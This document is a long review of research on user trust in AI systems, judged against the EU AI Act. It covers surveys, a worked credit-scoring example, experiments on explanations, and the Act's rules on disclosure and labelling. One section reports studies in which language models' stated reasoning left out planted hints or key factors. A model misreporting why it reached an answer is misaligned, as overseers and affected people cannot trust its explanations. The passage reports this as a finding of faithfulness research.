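Other researchers measure what correlates with trust. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them computer scientists. The students rated their overall trust in ChatGPT and seven of its perceived qualities on five-point scales. The table gives each quality's correlation with trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and shows whether the quality still had a statistically significant effect in a regression that included all seven. The last column lists the nearest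 requirement in the AI Act, although Articles 9 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems.

| Perceived quality | Correlation with trust | Significant alongside the others? | Nearest requirement in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.55 | Yes | Accuracy (Article 15) |
| Transparency | 0.44 | No | Information and notices (Articles 13 and 50) |
| Ease of use | 0.44 | No | None |
| Low ethical risk | 0.44 | Yes | Risk management and data governance (Articles 9 and 10) |
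| Predictability | 0.29 | No | Robustness (Article 15) |
| Reputation | 0.23 | No | None |
| Human-likeness | 0.14 (not significant) | No | None |

Together the seven qualities accounted for 44% of the variation in trust. Each extra point on expertise went with about a third of a point more trust, and each extra point on low ethical risk with about a fifth. Bouyzourn and Birch report secondary effects of transparency and ease of use in their abstract, but neither was significant in the regression. Both may still have modest effects, which a study of 115 students can easily miss. The students also gave all the ratings in the same questionnaire, and someone who likes ChatGPT will tend to rate it higher on everything.

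Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week also trusted it more, rating their trust at 3.4 out of 5, against 2.9 for the rest. General familiarity with language models made no difference, and students who said they understood how the models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than the others did (3.1 against 3.4). If that holds elsewhere, the AI Act's measures on AI literacy could lower trust, which would be good where trust is too high.

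Of all the tasks Bouyzourn and Birch asked students about, trust in ChatGPT's ability to find sources had the strongest correlation with overall trust (0.31), although ChatGPT was notorious for inventing sources. They see this as a sign of automation bias, which seems a stretch. The students gave sourcing the lowest trust rating of any task, 2.2 out of 5, so as a group they knew about the problem. The correlation shows only that students who trusted ChatGPT more overall were less harsh about its references.

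Larger reviews also find that performance is important. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI it covered. The link was stronger for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. Meta-analytic work also finds that moral judgments matter, and that people trust a system more if they think it follows rules with good intentions. Age and gender have inconsistent effects or none. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a significant but only moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust.

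Everett and colleagues found that people are less likely to see an AI system as unjust when they gain from its unfair decision. The trust of an approved borrower, or of a bank whose profits depend on the system, is therefore weak evidence of how the system treated the shopkeeper.

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers trust in AI generally among more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne team, funded by the consultancy KPMG, surveyed representative online panels between November 2024 and January 2025. About 54% of people were wary of trusting AI. Trust was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). People had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effects on society.

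The survey also complicates the Edinburgh finding about use. In the 17 countries the team had surveyed before, more employees used AI at work in 2024 than in 2022, but trust in it fell meaningfully in ten, including from 77% to 56% in Brazil and from 43% to 27% in Japan. People who trust a tool may use it more, while experience of its errors makes users as a whole more cautious. Gillespie and colleagues call the decline a healthy recalibration. It may be, but they did not measure how well the tools worked, and the tools changed a great deal between 2022 and 2024. If the tools improved, the decline could equally mean that people's trust became a poorer match for how well they worked.

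### How the predictors compare with the law

The AI Act does require actual performance, but the studies that found performance to have the strongest link to trust mostly measured how people perceive it. Perceived performance matches actual performance when users can check the results. One Edinburgh student trusted ChatGPT to debug code "because either it gets it right or I still have the bug". The loan officer gets such feedback only on the loans he approves, and the shopkeeper gets none, so Article 15 could make the scoring system much better without affecting her trust.

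People's own experience of a system is a strong cue for trust. No article of the Act can supply that experience, but the rules could affect how informative it is, for instance by making a bank show its staff the outcomes of past scores. The Act has no rule on reputation, which had only a weak link with trust in Edinburgh but may matter more to people without experience of a system, because they have less information to rely on.

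The Act's other requirements hardly appear in these studies. The people surveyed don't see logs or technical documentation, and many don't even know that there is a system to judge. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, reports that about half of respondents feel they don't understand AI, or when and how it is used. Documentation is therefore unlikely to increase trust directly, though it can still lead to better systems.

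### Measuring trust

Most of these results come from questionnaires, which often mix different concepts. Schlicker and colleagues examine the items in a widely used scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. "I can trust the system" is about trust, "The system has integrity" is about perceived trustworthiness, and "I am familiar with the system" is about neither, since people can trust something unfamiliar. Because the items measure different things, adding up the answers gives a score with no clear meaning.

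Newer scales try to separate these ideas, with mixed results. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues asked 752 British users to rate their main language model on eight qualities, including truthfulness, privacy, accountability and compliance with the law. The ratings were so closely correlated that the eight items work as a single measure. The paper reports this as a sign of reliability, which it is for an overall score. But few users can know whether a provider complies with the law, so many may have answered from a general impression. If so, a developer might become more accountable without any change in its accountability rating, and a pleasant interface might raise all eight ratings.

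In some settings, people can distinguish between ability, benevolence and integrity when judging an AI system. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) found that these were separate factors in an experiment with 270 users of an AI assistant built into an online platform, with the greatest overlap between ability and integrity. A cue about what a system can do does not necessarily change people's views about whether its makers are honest.

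Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual signs of trust: following a system's advice, delegating decisions to it, supervising it less and deciding faster. Some researchers use physical signals as well. Lower skin conductance, a sign of less mental effort and arousal, tends to go with more trust, and one team estimated drivers' trust in an autonomous car from their heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. These methods can track trust from minute to minute, while a questionnaire measures it once.

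People often rely on AI more or less than their stated trust would suggest. Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people said they trusted a system but didn't use it, sometimes because the stakes seemed too high. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but changed their minds by similar amounts after hearing from either. In the Melbourne survey, most people were wary of AI, yet two thirds used it regularly.

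This is partly because the two methods measure different things. A questionnaire measures an attitude, often towards "AI" in general, while behaviour concerns one output on one occasion and may depend more on an employer's instructions than on trust. People also describe their own behaviour imperfectly, and summaries of their answers can be less accurate still. Gillespie and colleagues' headline figure is that 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output at work without evaluating it. That includes 24% who said they rarely did this. The remaining 42% said they did it at least sometimes, though this figure too measures reliance rather than trust.

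People affected by an AI system may not do anything that shows whether they trust it. The shopkeeper never chooses whether to follow the score, so the only way to find out whether she trusts it is to ask her.

### One hundred loan decisions

Suppose the bank's system makes the right recommendation in 80 of 100 cases. The loan officer follows 70 of the recommendations, 60 right and 10 wrong. The bank then tries two new screen designs that don't change the recommendations. With either design, the officer follows 85.

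| | Follows, system right | Follows, system wrong | Rejects, system right | Rejects, system wrong | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Design A | 75 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Design B | 65 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 65 |

A good decision here means following a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. If the bank measures trust by how many recommendations the officer follows, trust has risen equally under both designs. But with design A, he catches the same 10 errors as before and accepts 15 more of the right recommendations. With design B, he follows every wrong recommendation and rejects only right ones. Following every recommendation would produce 80 good decisions. The officer makes fewer than that with design B, as he did with the original screen, so in both cases the bank would do better without his judgement. He makes more than 80 only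 with design A.

Whether design B also improves calibration depends on what calibration means. Schlicker and colleagues find three meanings in the research: an accurate perception of trustworthiness, a level of trust that matches a feature of the system such as its accuracy, and behaviour in which people follow right outputs and reject wrong ones. By a crude version of the second meaning, the two designs are equally good. The officer used to follow the system 10 fewer times than its 80% accuracy warranted, and with either design he now follows it 5 times more than warranted. The designs differ on the third meaning. With design A, he follows 94% of right recommendations, up from 75%, and still 50% of wrong ones. With design B, he follows 81% of the right ones and 100% of the wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues would call this calibrated behaviour rather than calibrated trust, which is fair,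 since the table records only reliance. But only design A improves this kind of calibration, which is the kind that protects applicants.

Design A beats the original screen whatever mistakes cost the bank, because it reduces one kind of mistake and leaves the other unchanged. Design B prevents 5 wrongly rejected recommendations but adds 10 wrongly followed ones, so it is worthwhile only if wrongly rejecting a recommendation costs more than twice as much as wrongly following one.

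In an experiment, researchers can fill in the whole table because they know the right answers, but the bank doesn't know them for the applicants it turned away. Its records would show that the officer now follows 85 recommendations instead of 70, and a manager could easily take either design for a success.

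## Documentation and explanations

The AI Act requires companies to produce a lot of information about high-risk systems, but most of it goes to authorities and other companies, and very little reaches the people whose trust the European Commission hopes to win. For example, a bank receives a manual for its credit-scoring system, while a shopkeeper applying for credit can ask the bank to explain its decision. To test whether such information gives people the right amount of trust, researchers usually attach explanations to an AI system's advice and check whether people follow the good advice and reject the bad.

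### Who receives what

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, shows who writes each document and who can read it. The table groups the main duties by recipient and also includes the explanation that affected people can request under Article 86.

| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it | Main content |
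|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | National authorities and notified bodies | Evidence that the system meets the high-risk requirements |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployers | Purpose, accuracy, limits, foreseeable risks, oversight measures |
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Developer of a general-purpose AI model | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model | Training, testing, capabilities and limits |
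| Training summary (Article 53) | Developer of a general-purpose AI model | The public | Content used for training |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers, including banks that score credit | Market surveillance authority | Who might suffer harm, and what the deployer would do about it |
| Explanation on request (Article 86) | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

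The provider must write the technical documentation before it sells the system and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that carry out some conformity assessments, also use it. Small companies could already submit a simplified version, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger companies.

The bank receives the instructions for use, but some of their most useful items are conditional. The provider reports the system's performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and describes the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".

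Article 53 matters if the scoring system contains a general-purpose model, such as a language model that reads applicants' business plans. The model's developer has to give documentation to the company that builds the scoring system, but not to the bank or its customers. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their models pose systemic risks. The public gets a summary of the training content, which doesn't help anyone judge a credit score.

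Only Article 86 gives the shopkeeper information about her own case. If she asks, the bank must give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision affects her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law, such as data protection law, already provides it. The bank knows the system less well than the provider does, so the quality of its explanation depends partly on the provider's manual.

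She may be able to find the manual. Providers must register most systems of this kind in an EU database, and the 2024 text of Annex VIII required them to upload the instructions for use. In the trustworthiness assessment model, the cue would be available to her, but she would still have to detect it. She would need to know the system's name, which the bank doesn't have to tell her, and then read a document written for banks.

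### An accuracy figure on its way to the applicant

Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Suppose the provider tests the system on 10,000 past loans, of which 1,000 ended in default. The system flags 800 borrowers as bad risks, of whom 500 defaulted and 300 repaid in full. It misses the other 500 borrowers who defaulted. That makes 800 mistakes in 10,000 cases, so the provider truthfully declares an accuracy of 92%.

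The provider also knows that, in its test, the system was right about 94% of the 9,000 borrowers on a salary but only 74% of the 1,000 self-employed ones. If it decides that a breakdown isn't "appropriate", the bank never sees these figures. The provider knows too that everyone in the test had received a loan, so the test didn't measure the system's accuracy for people whom banks turned away.

The bank's risk department reads the manual, but the loan officer attends a training session, where he reads on a slide that the system is "over 90% accurate". He doesn't learn when the provider ran the test, who was in it, or how many of the errors involved flagging good borrowers. Nothing on the slide gives him a reason to be more careful with self-employed applicants.

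If the shopkeeper asks, she hears that the bank uses a reliable system. Nobody in the chain has lied to her, but her Article 86 explanation need not include an error rate. The 92% would mislead her anyway, because it describes the system's record with all borrowers, and she is one of those it flagged. In the test, three in eight flagged borrowers repaid. That figure would help her decide whether to contest the refusal, and the provider could have calculated it from its own results.

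### Explanations that reassure, persuade or overload

Explanations of individual decisions sometimes help in the way lawmakers intend. If a loan officer sees that an applicant's low score rests mainly on a missed payment, and he knows that the bank lost the payment through a clerical error, he can overrule the score. But such explanations could make him more confident in every score, including the inaccurate ones, simply because each comes with a reason.

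In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested how explanations affected trust among 103 people on an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh and lenient graders. Some learners saw only their final grade, some also read a short description of the adjustment, and some saw all three: the final grade, the description and the original grades. Among learners who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of information made no reliable difference to trust. Among those with a disappointing grade, average trust on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.0 with the grade alone, 3.7 with the description and 2.8 with the original grades added.

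Kizilcec concluded that designers should offer neither too little transparency nor too much. That makes sense if the aim is to raise trust, but the experiment did not test whether the grades were right, so it can't show which group trusted them to the right degree. The description included a claim that a statistical procedure had corrected for bias, which is comforting whether or not the procedure works. The original grades may have confused people, as Kizilcec suggests, or they may have revealed that the graders disagreed. The exact pattern is also uncertain, because dividing participants by three versions and two kinds of learner left an average of only about 17 people per group.

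To find out whether people trust the right outputs, researchers need tasks with known answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. The AI system was 84% accurate on the reviews and 65% accurate on the logic questions, roughly as good as people working alone. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases that supported the recommendation.

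On the beer reviews, people got 82% right on their own, 89% with the system's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when an explanation was added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a member of the research team wrote them. But on the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the system's preferred answer made people more likely to accept it, which raised their accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong.

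The book reviews were an exception, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the system was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot most of its mistakes. An explanation likewise helps the loan officer with the lost payment because he knows something that lets him check it, but in other cases he often won't have that knowledge.

Information about a model can also hinder the people using it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Everyone in the main groups saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand it. However,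 they followed its predictions no more closely than the others did, although the model was more accurate than they were.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how well people corrected a model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The price was much too high because the model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who had seen the formula could see the reason for the error, yet they corrected the price less than people who had not. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the odd layout, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In another experiment, where everyone made their own estimate before seeing the model's, people who had seen the formula corrected the price better than those who had not. Article 13 of the EU AI Act asks for instructions that are both "concise"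 and "complete", but a provider worried about fines will probably favour completeness.

### More trust, hardly better decisions

Later work largely confirms that explanations do little for accuracy. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People given AI advice with explanations did much better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the advice alone (7,706 participants). Assuming a normal distribution, the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of the people with advice alone, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

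Even that may be an overestimate, because the gain was only 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that list the most influential features, those that give similar examples and those that show what would have changed the result.

Haag measured accuracy, whereas the meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis measured trust and found that it correlated moderately with explainability. Together they suggest that explanations raise trust more than they improve decisions. The comparison is rough, since the two pooled different studies, and a small average can hide large effects in opposite directions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, found effects in both directions. The measures tested,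 which were not only explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), offer a reason why effects might cancel out. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, with help from an AI system whose advice included some planted errors. About half the participants saw which features of the car had influenced the system's answer, and these explanations made the system seem more transparent. Other things being equal, people who found the system more transparent adopted wrong advice less often. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, both of which were associated with adopting wrong advice more often, and on balance they adopted more wrong advice.

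Matschak and colleagues emphasise this harm, but perceived transparency was also associated with adopting more correct advice. The two overall effects are almost identical in size, which looks more like a general rise in reliance than a special weakness for bad advice. The team measured trust and responsibility in a survey after the task rather than varying them, so their causal explanation is partly an assumption. The part about responsibility is still worrying for a bank, because a loan officer who can point to a printed reason may feel that the decision is no longer quite his own.

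### When a language model explains itself

Many of these experiments used simple models, or explanations from a separate statistical method. Language models can write explanations themselves, and a bank could use one to turn a score into a letter to the applicant. The letter would be fluent but might not be faithful, meaning the reasons it gives might not be the ones that produced the result.

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model then switches its answer to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time. They were still more faithful than models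 that don't write out these steps. Faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so newer models may do better or worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models appeared faithful while leaving out key factors.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the steps to reach its answer. At other times the reasoning can be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer. A letter explaining a credit score is at risk of this if another system has already produced the score, because the language model doesn't need its stated reasons to reach the result and little keeps them accurate. The letter might attribute a shopkeeper's low score to her short trading history when her postcode lowered it most. She could then wait two years, apply again and get the same refusal.

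A person reading an unfaithful explanation would probably not notice that it was unfaithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time found unfaithful ones as trustworthy as genuine ones. The paper's own experiment tested whether explanations help people catch a language model's mistakes. In it, 125 high school graduates judged answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an argument but rarely enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

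| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy rates that Palod and colleagues report. They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their results are more favorable to explanations. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only about 2. People who saw only the answers did worst, barely better than chance.

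Showing both sides produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but with 25 people in each group, the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. In an earlier study, Bansal and colleagues showed people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI system was unsure. People agreed less with the system's recommendations in those cases, but they did not get more answers right. Two-sided explanations still deserve a larger trial, because commercial systems tend to offer one-sided ones.

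Some of the effect on trust seems to come from a feeling of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to visual explanations of AI decisions raised people's trust, and about 94% of that increase came through their sense that they understood the system. But understanding isn't enough to catch mistakes, since people in the apartment experiments understood the formula and still missed the error. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations raised trust whether they used rules, pictures or ordinary language. People may have followed the rule of thumb that a system that can explain itself must be good, though all three formats may also have conveyed the same useful content.

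In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered twelve questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The sample was small, but accuracy and confidence rose by similar amounts.

### When trust should fall

An explanation can also reveal faults. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that checks a language model's answers about research papers against the evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, by a medium-sized margin. That was a reasonable response, because the tool had shown some of them errors they would otherwise have missed, though it would count as a failure if the purpose of transparency were to increase trust. Disappointingly, participants still relied on the model about as much as before. Several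 made few edits because they were short of time, as a loan officer with four minutes per file would be.

Other cues can affect users' behaviour more than explanations do. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. A provider that wants to sell its system has little reason to make inconsistencies visible, so a regulator might have to require it.

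In the doctoral thesis *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski (2024) calls the evidence that explanations increase trust "inconclusive" and argues that people should keep some distrust of systems that deserve it. The second point may help explain the first. A good explanation should raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one, so researchers who averaged over both kinds of system could find no effect even if the explanations worked perfectly. Suppose the shopkeeper asks for her explanation and discovers that the bank has counted a stranger's debts as hers. Her trust in the bank would collapse, even though the explanation she received under Article 86 worked as intended.

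### Readers with the power to act

Lawmakers did not intend most of these documents for users. Authorities use the technical file to check the provider's claims, and auditors or courts can use it years later to find out what the provider knew. It should therefore not be judged by whether it reassures the loan officer. Scharowski likewise distinguishes explanations by purpose: developers use them to find errors, regulators to check compliance, and ordinary users mainly to decide whether to trust the system.

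This is a good reply for Article 11. An inspector has training, time and the power to demand more information, which the crowd workers in the experiments did not have. She also gets better information than the bank does. Annex IV, which sets out the contents of the technical file, requires accuracy figures for the specific groups the system is intended to be used on, without the qualifier "when appropriate", so she could see both the 94% and the 74%. The duty may also improve the system before anyone opens the file, because the provider has to calculate the figure for self-employed borrowers in order to record it. Much the same applies to the model documentation under Article 53, whose readers are authorities and other developers.

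But the experiments on users can't show whether documentation helps inspectors find faults. A useful study would compare how many faults inspectors find with and without a technical file. The reply also creates a problem for the Commission, because documents written for inspectors can reassure the public only if people trust the inspectors.

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. They argue that disclosure achieves little if the people who see a problem can't do anything about it. An organisation can bury the important facts under a mass of others. People can look inside a system without understanding it, and a system that keeps changing may no longer match its description. They also argue that transparency doesn't necessarily build trust.

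Their argument about power supports the reply, because an authority can order a provider to withdraw a system and the shopkeeper can't. The other limits apply to authorities too. A thousand-page file can overwhelm an inspector, and it may describe last year's version of the system, although Article 11 requires the provider to keep the file up to date. Ananny and Crawford also want people to look across a system, at the institutions and people around it, as well as inside it. The technical file mainly covers what the provider built, but outcomes for self-employed applicants also depend on how the bank's staff use the scores, which the provider may know little about.

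The reply does not work for Article 13. Its stated purpose is to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and "use it appropriately", which predicts what people will do with information. The right test is therefore whether people can tell good advice from bad, and so far explanations have mostly done poorly on it. The experiments used explanations of single outputs, not instructions for the whole system, so the instructions still need testing. A trial could give some loan officers the system's overall accuracy and others its accuracy for each group of applicants, then compare how the officers treat self-employed applicants.

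Explanations under Article 86 should be tested by whether they help people decide when to challenge a decision. The shopkeeper wants to know why the bank refused her and whether to contest it, and measuring her trust or the loan officer's accuracy wouldn't show whether the explanation helped her. Researchers could give refused applicants explanations of sound and unsound refusals, and see whether people with unsound refusals are more likely to contest them. A well-written letter with the wrong reasons would fail this test, even if the shopkeeper found it convincing.

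## Notices and labels that disclose the use of AI

Telling people that AI is involved is much simpler than explaining how it reached a result. A notice fits on a screen, needs no statistics and can reach people who will never read technical documentation. But experiments have repeatedly found that people trust someone less once they learn that they used AI, which gives those who can avoid disclosing their use a reason not to disclose it.

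### Who has to tell whom

Article 50 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, contains four duties to disclose the use of AI. Article 26(11) adds another for high-risk systems.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Main exception | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider of a chatbot or other interactive system | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
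| Article 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing, such as spellchecking | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Article 50(3) | Deployer of a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to it | Lawful use against crime | 2 August 2026 |
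| Article 50(4) | Deployer that produces deepfakes, or text informing the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text with human review and an editor who takes responsibility; lighter rules for art and satire | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer of a high-risk system that makes or helps to make decisions about people | Tell those people that it uses the system on them | | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |

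These duties cover only part of the shopkeeper's loan application. If she applies through a chatbot on the bank's website, the chatbot must identify itself as AI. The scoring system need not, because she never interacts with it, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) place such background systems outside Article 50(1). The AI Act won't require the bank to tell her about the scoring system until December 2027. If a language model drafts her refusal letter and the loan officer properly reviews and sends it, the bank needn't tell her about the model, because the guidelines treat the officer as the one she is dealing with.

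Where Article 50(1) does apply, the European Commission interprets it strictly. A provider can call the use of AI obvious only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt about it. It isn't enough that people generally know chatbots exist. A sentence in the terms and conditions doesn't meet the disclosure requirement, and neither does the word "assistant" or a banner stating that "services on this website use AI". AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, must also disclose whom they are acting for. One prominent notice at the start is usually sufficient, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including financial advice.

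The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their formal adoption until translations were ready. By early November, the Commission had posted them on its website in most of the EU's other languages.

### Marks for software and labels for people

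The marks that Article 50(2) requires are invisible to someone looking at a picture, but software can read them, and providers must make a means of detection available. Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information at the latest when they first encounter the content, which an invisible mark cannot do by itself. The European Commission avoids this problem by interpreting "first exposure" as the moment when somebody decides to check. People who have no suspicions and do not check are therefore not informed, although journalists, researchers and platforms can still use the marks to check content for them.

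Deepfakes need a label that people can see or hear without special tools. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video, made or altered by AI, that resembles an "existing" person, thing, place or event and that someone would wrongly take to be genuine or truthful. The guidelines extend "existing" to anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person may count, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. This makes sense as protection against fraud, but it reads the word broadly, and a court may not accept that reading. An AI-generated image in an advertisement can also be a deepfake if it makes the product look better than it is.

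The Act leaves a large gap for private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional reasons and posts it on social media has no duty under the Act to label it. A platform that only distributes the content has no such duty either, though the Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The company that provides the generator must still mark the file.

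To make these duties workable, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises what companies take on if they sign:

- Providers generally combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable enough. Simpler rules apply to plain text, which can't carry embedded metadata.
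- They offer detection tools, generally free of charge, and must make watermark detection work across companies by 2 February 2027.
- Deployers put a visible label on deepfakes and on the public-interest text that Article 50(4) covers. The Commission has designed a standard icon for this.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. Signing it doesn't prove that a company complies, and national authorities can still investigate signatories. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods and can expect closer scrutiny. Fines for breaking Article 50 go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

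China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, impose legal duties on companies, platforms and users. Companies must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and add a visible or audible one where the content could mislead the public. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find one. If they find none but detect other traces of AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI output. People who post AI-generated content, including private individuals, must declare it.

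California's AI Transparency Act takes effect on 2 August 2026 and covers developers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. The law doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment requires large platforms to show people any such information about a file's origin from January 2027, and makers of cameras and phones will have a similar duty to build in disclosures from 2028.

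### The penalty for admitting it

The European Commission's introductory web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, says the rules should "foster trust and integrity in the information ecosystem" and help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that the code also aims to promote uptake. These aims conflict if a label reduces people's trust in what it labels.

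A label that discloses AI use often reduces trust, at least when it concerns a person's work. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In all 13, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives figures for three of the tasks. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

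Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. Participants who often used AI themselves also trusted others less for it. According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article by the two researchers, a positive view of technology reduced the effect only slightly.

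OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the experiments, attributes the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people see the behaviour as less proper for someone in that role. Schilke and Reimann broke this down further in a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, in which they asked 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of the 130, 54 had no objection. The other 76 had concerns, mainly that using AI wasn't normal practice, that she wasn't putting in the effort, and that it was insincere. One said she was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology".

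In the follow-up's main experiment, 94 participants imagined working for a warehouse company and read a notice dismissing a coworker. Some saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, the average participant who didn't see the disclosure trusted him more than about 68% of those who did. With so few participants, the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large, but the result is consistent with the earlier ones.

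The experiments show that disclosure can reduce trust, but they don't show that the people who lost trust were wrong. A boss who has ChatGPT write a dismissal letter reveals something about how much care he takes over dismissing people. The professor is a harder case, because AI might make his grading fairer or less fair. Participants couldn't know which, so nobody can tell whether a 16% fall in trust was too large or too small.

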